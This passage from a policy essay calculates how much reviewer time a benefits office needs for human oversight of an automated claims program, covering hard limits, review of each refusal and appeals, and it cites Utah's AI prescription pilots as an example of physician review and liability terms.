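Hard limits also use up review time. If 60 refusals a day might lead to eviction, spending four minutes on each takes 240 of the 400 minutes. Every category the office adds leaves less time for files chosen by risk or at random, and if the list grows long enough, each file will again get only 24 seconds.

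The people who write the limits have to foresee the kind of disaster they want to prevent, so limits can be incomplete in the same way instructions can. Even a program with a clean record can fail in a new way after an update. The office can return updated programs to the first stage, where new programs start, but a program that is updated often might then never leave it.

### People who are owed a human decision

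Some people object to using risk scores to select decisions for human review, even if the scores are excellent. If a claimant is owed a human decision, they are still owed one when the chance of error is only 0.1%. The office could let the program grant claims alone but require a person to approve each refusal. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 daily decisions are refusals. One reviewer working 400 minutes a day could give each refusal only 80 seconds. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the refusals need 3,600 minutes of review a day, or nine reviewers.

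Appeals take less reviewer time because only some people ask for them. Utah's pilots offer something similar. Acne patients can message a physician through the app at any time at no extra charge. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials told the medical board that patients and pharmacists in the renewal pilot can always request a physician's review, and that complex cases go to a physician automatically.

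The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. So an injured patient can hold the company responsible even if no physician saw the prescription.

An office that relies on appeals has to set aside reviewers' time for them. If one in ten refused claimants appeals and each appeal takes 12 minutes, the resulting 30 appeals use 360 of the reviewer's 400 minutes. The office then needs a second reviewer for the selective and random checks, or it will examine only the files of people who appeal.

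The people who appeal may not be the ones with the strongest claims. Someone who is ill, can't read the decision letter or assumes that the computer must be right may never appeal. The office can help by stating plainly that no person has examined the claim and by making it easy to ask for a human review. It can also continue existing payments until an official decides whether to stop them. New claimants have no payment to continue, so an appeal may still come too late for them.

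Appeals also don't satisfy someone who believes that a person must judge a claim before the office refuses it. An office that accepts this view has to hire the other eight reviewers or stop letting the program refuse claims.
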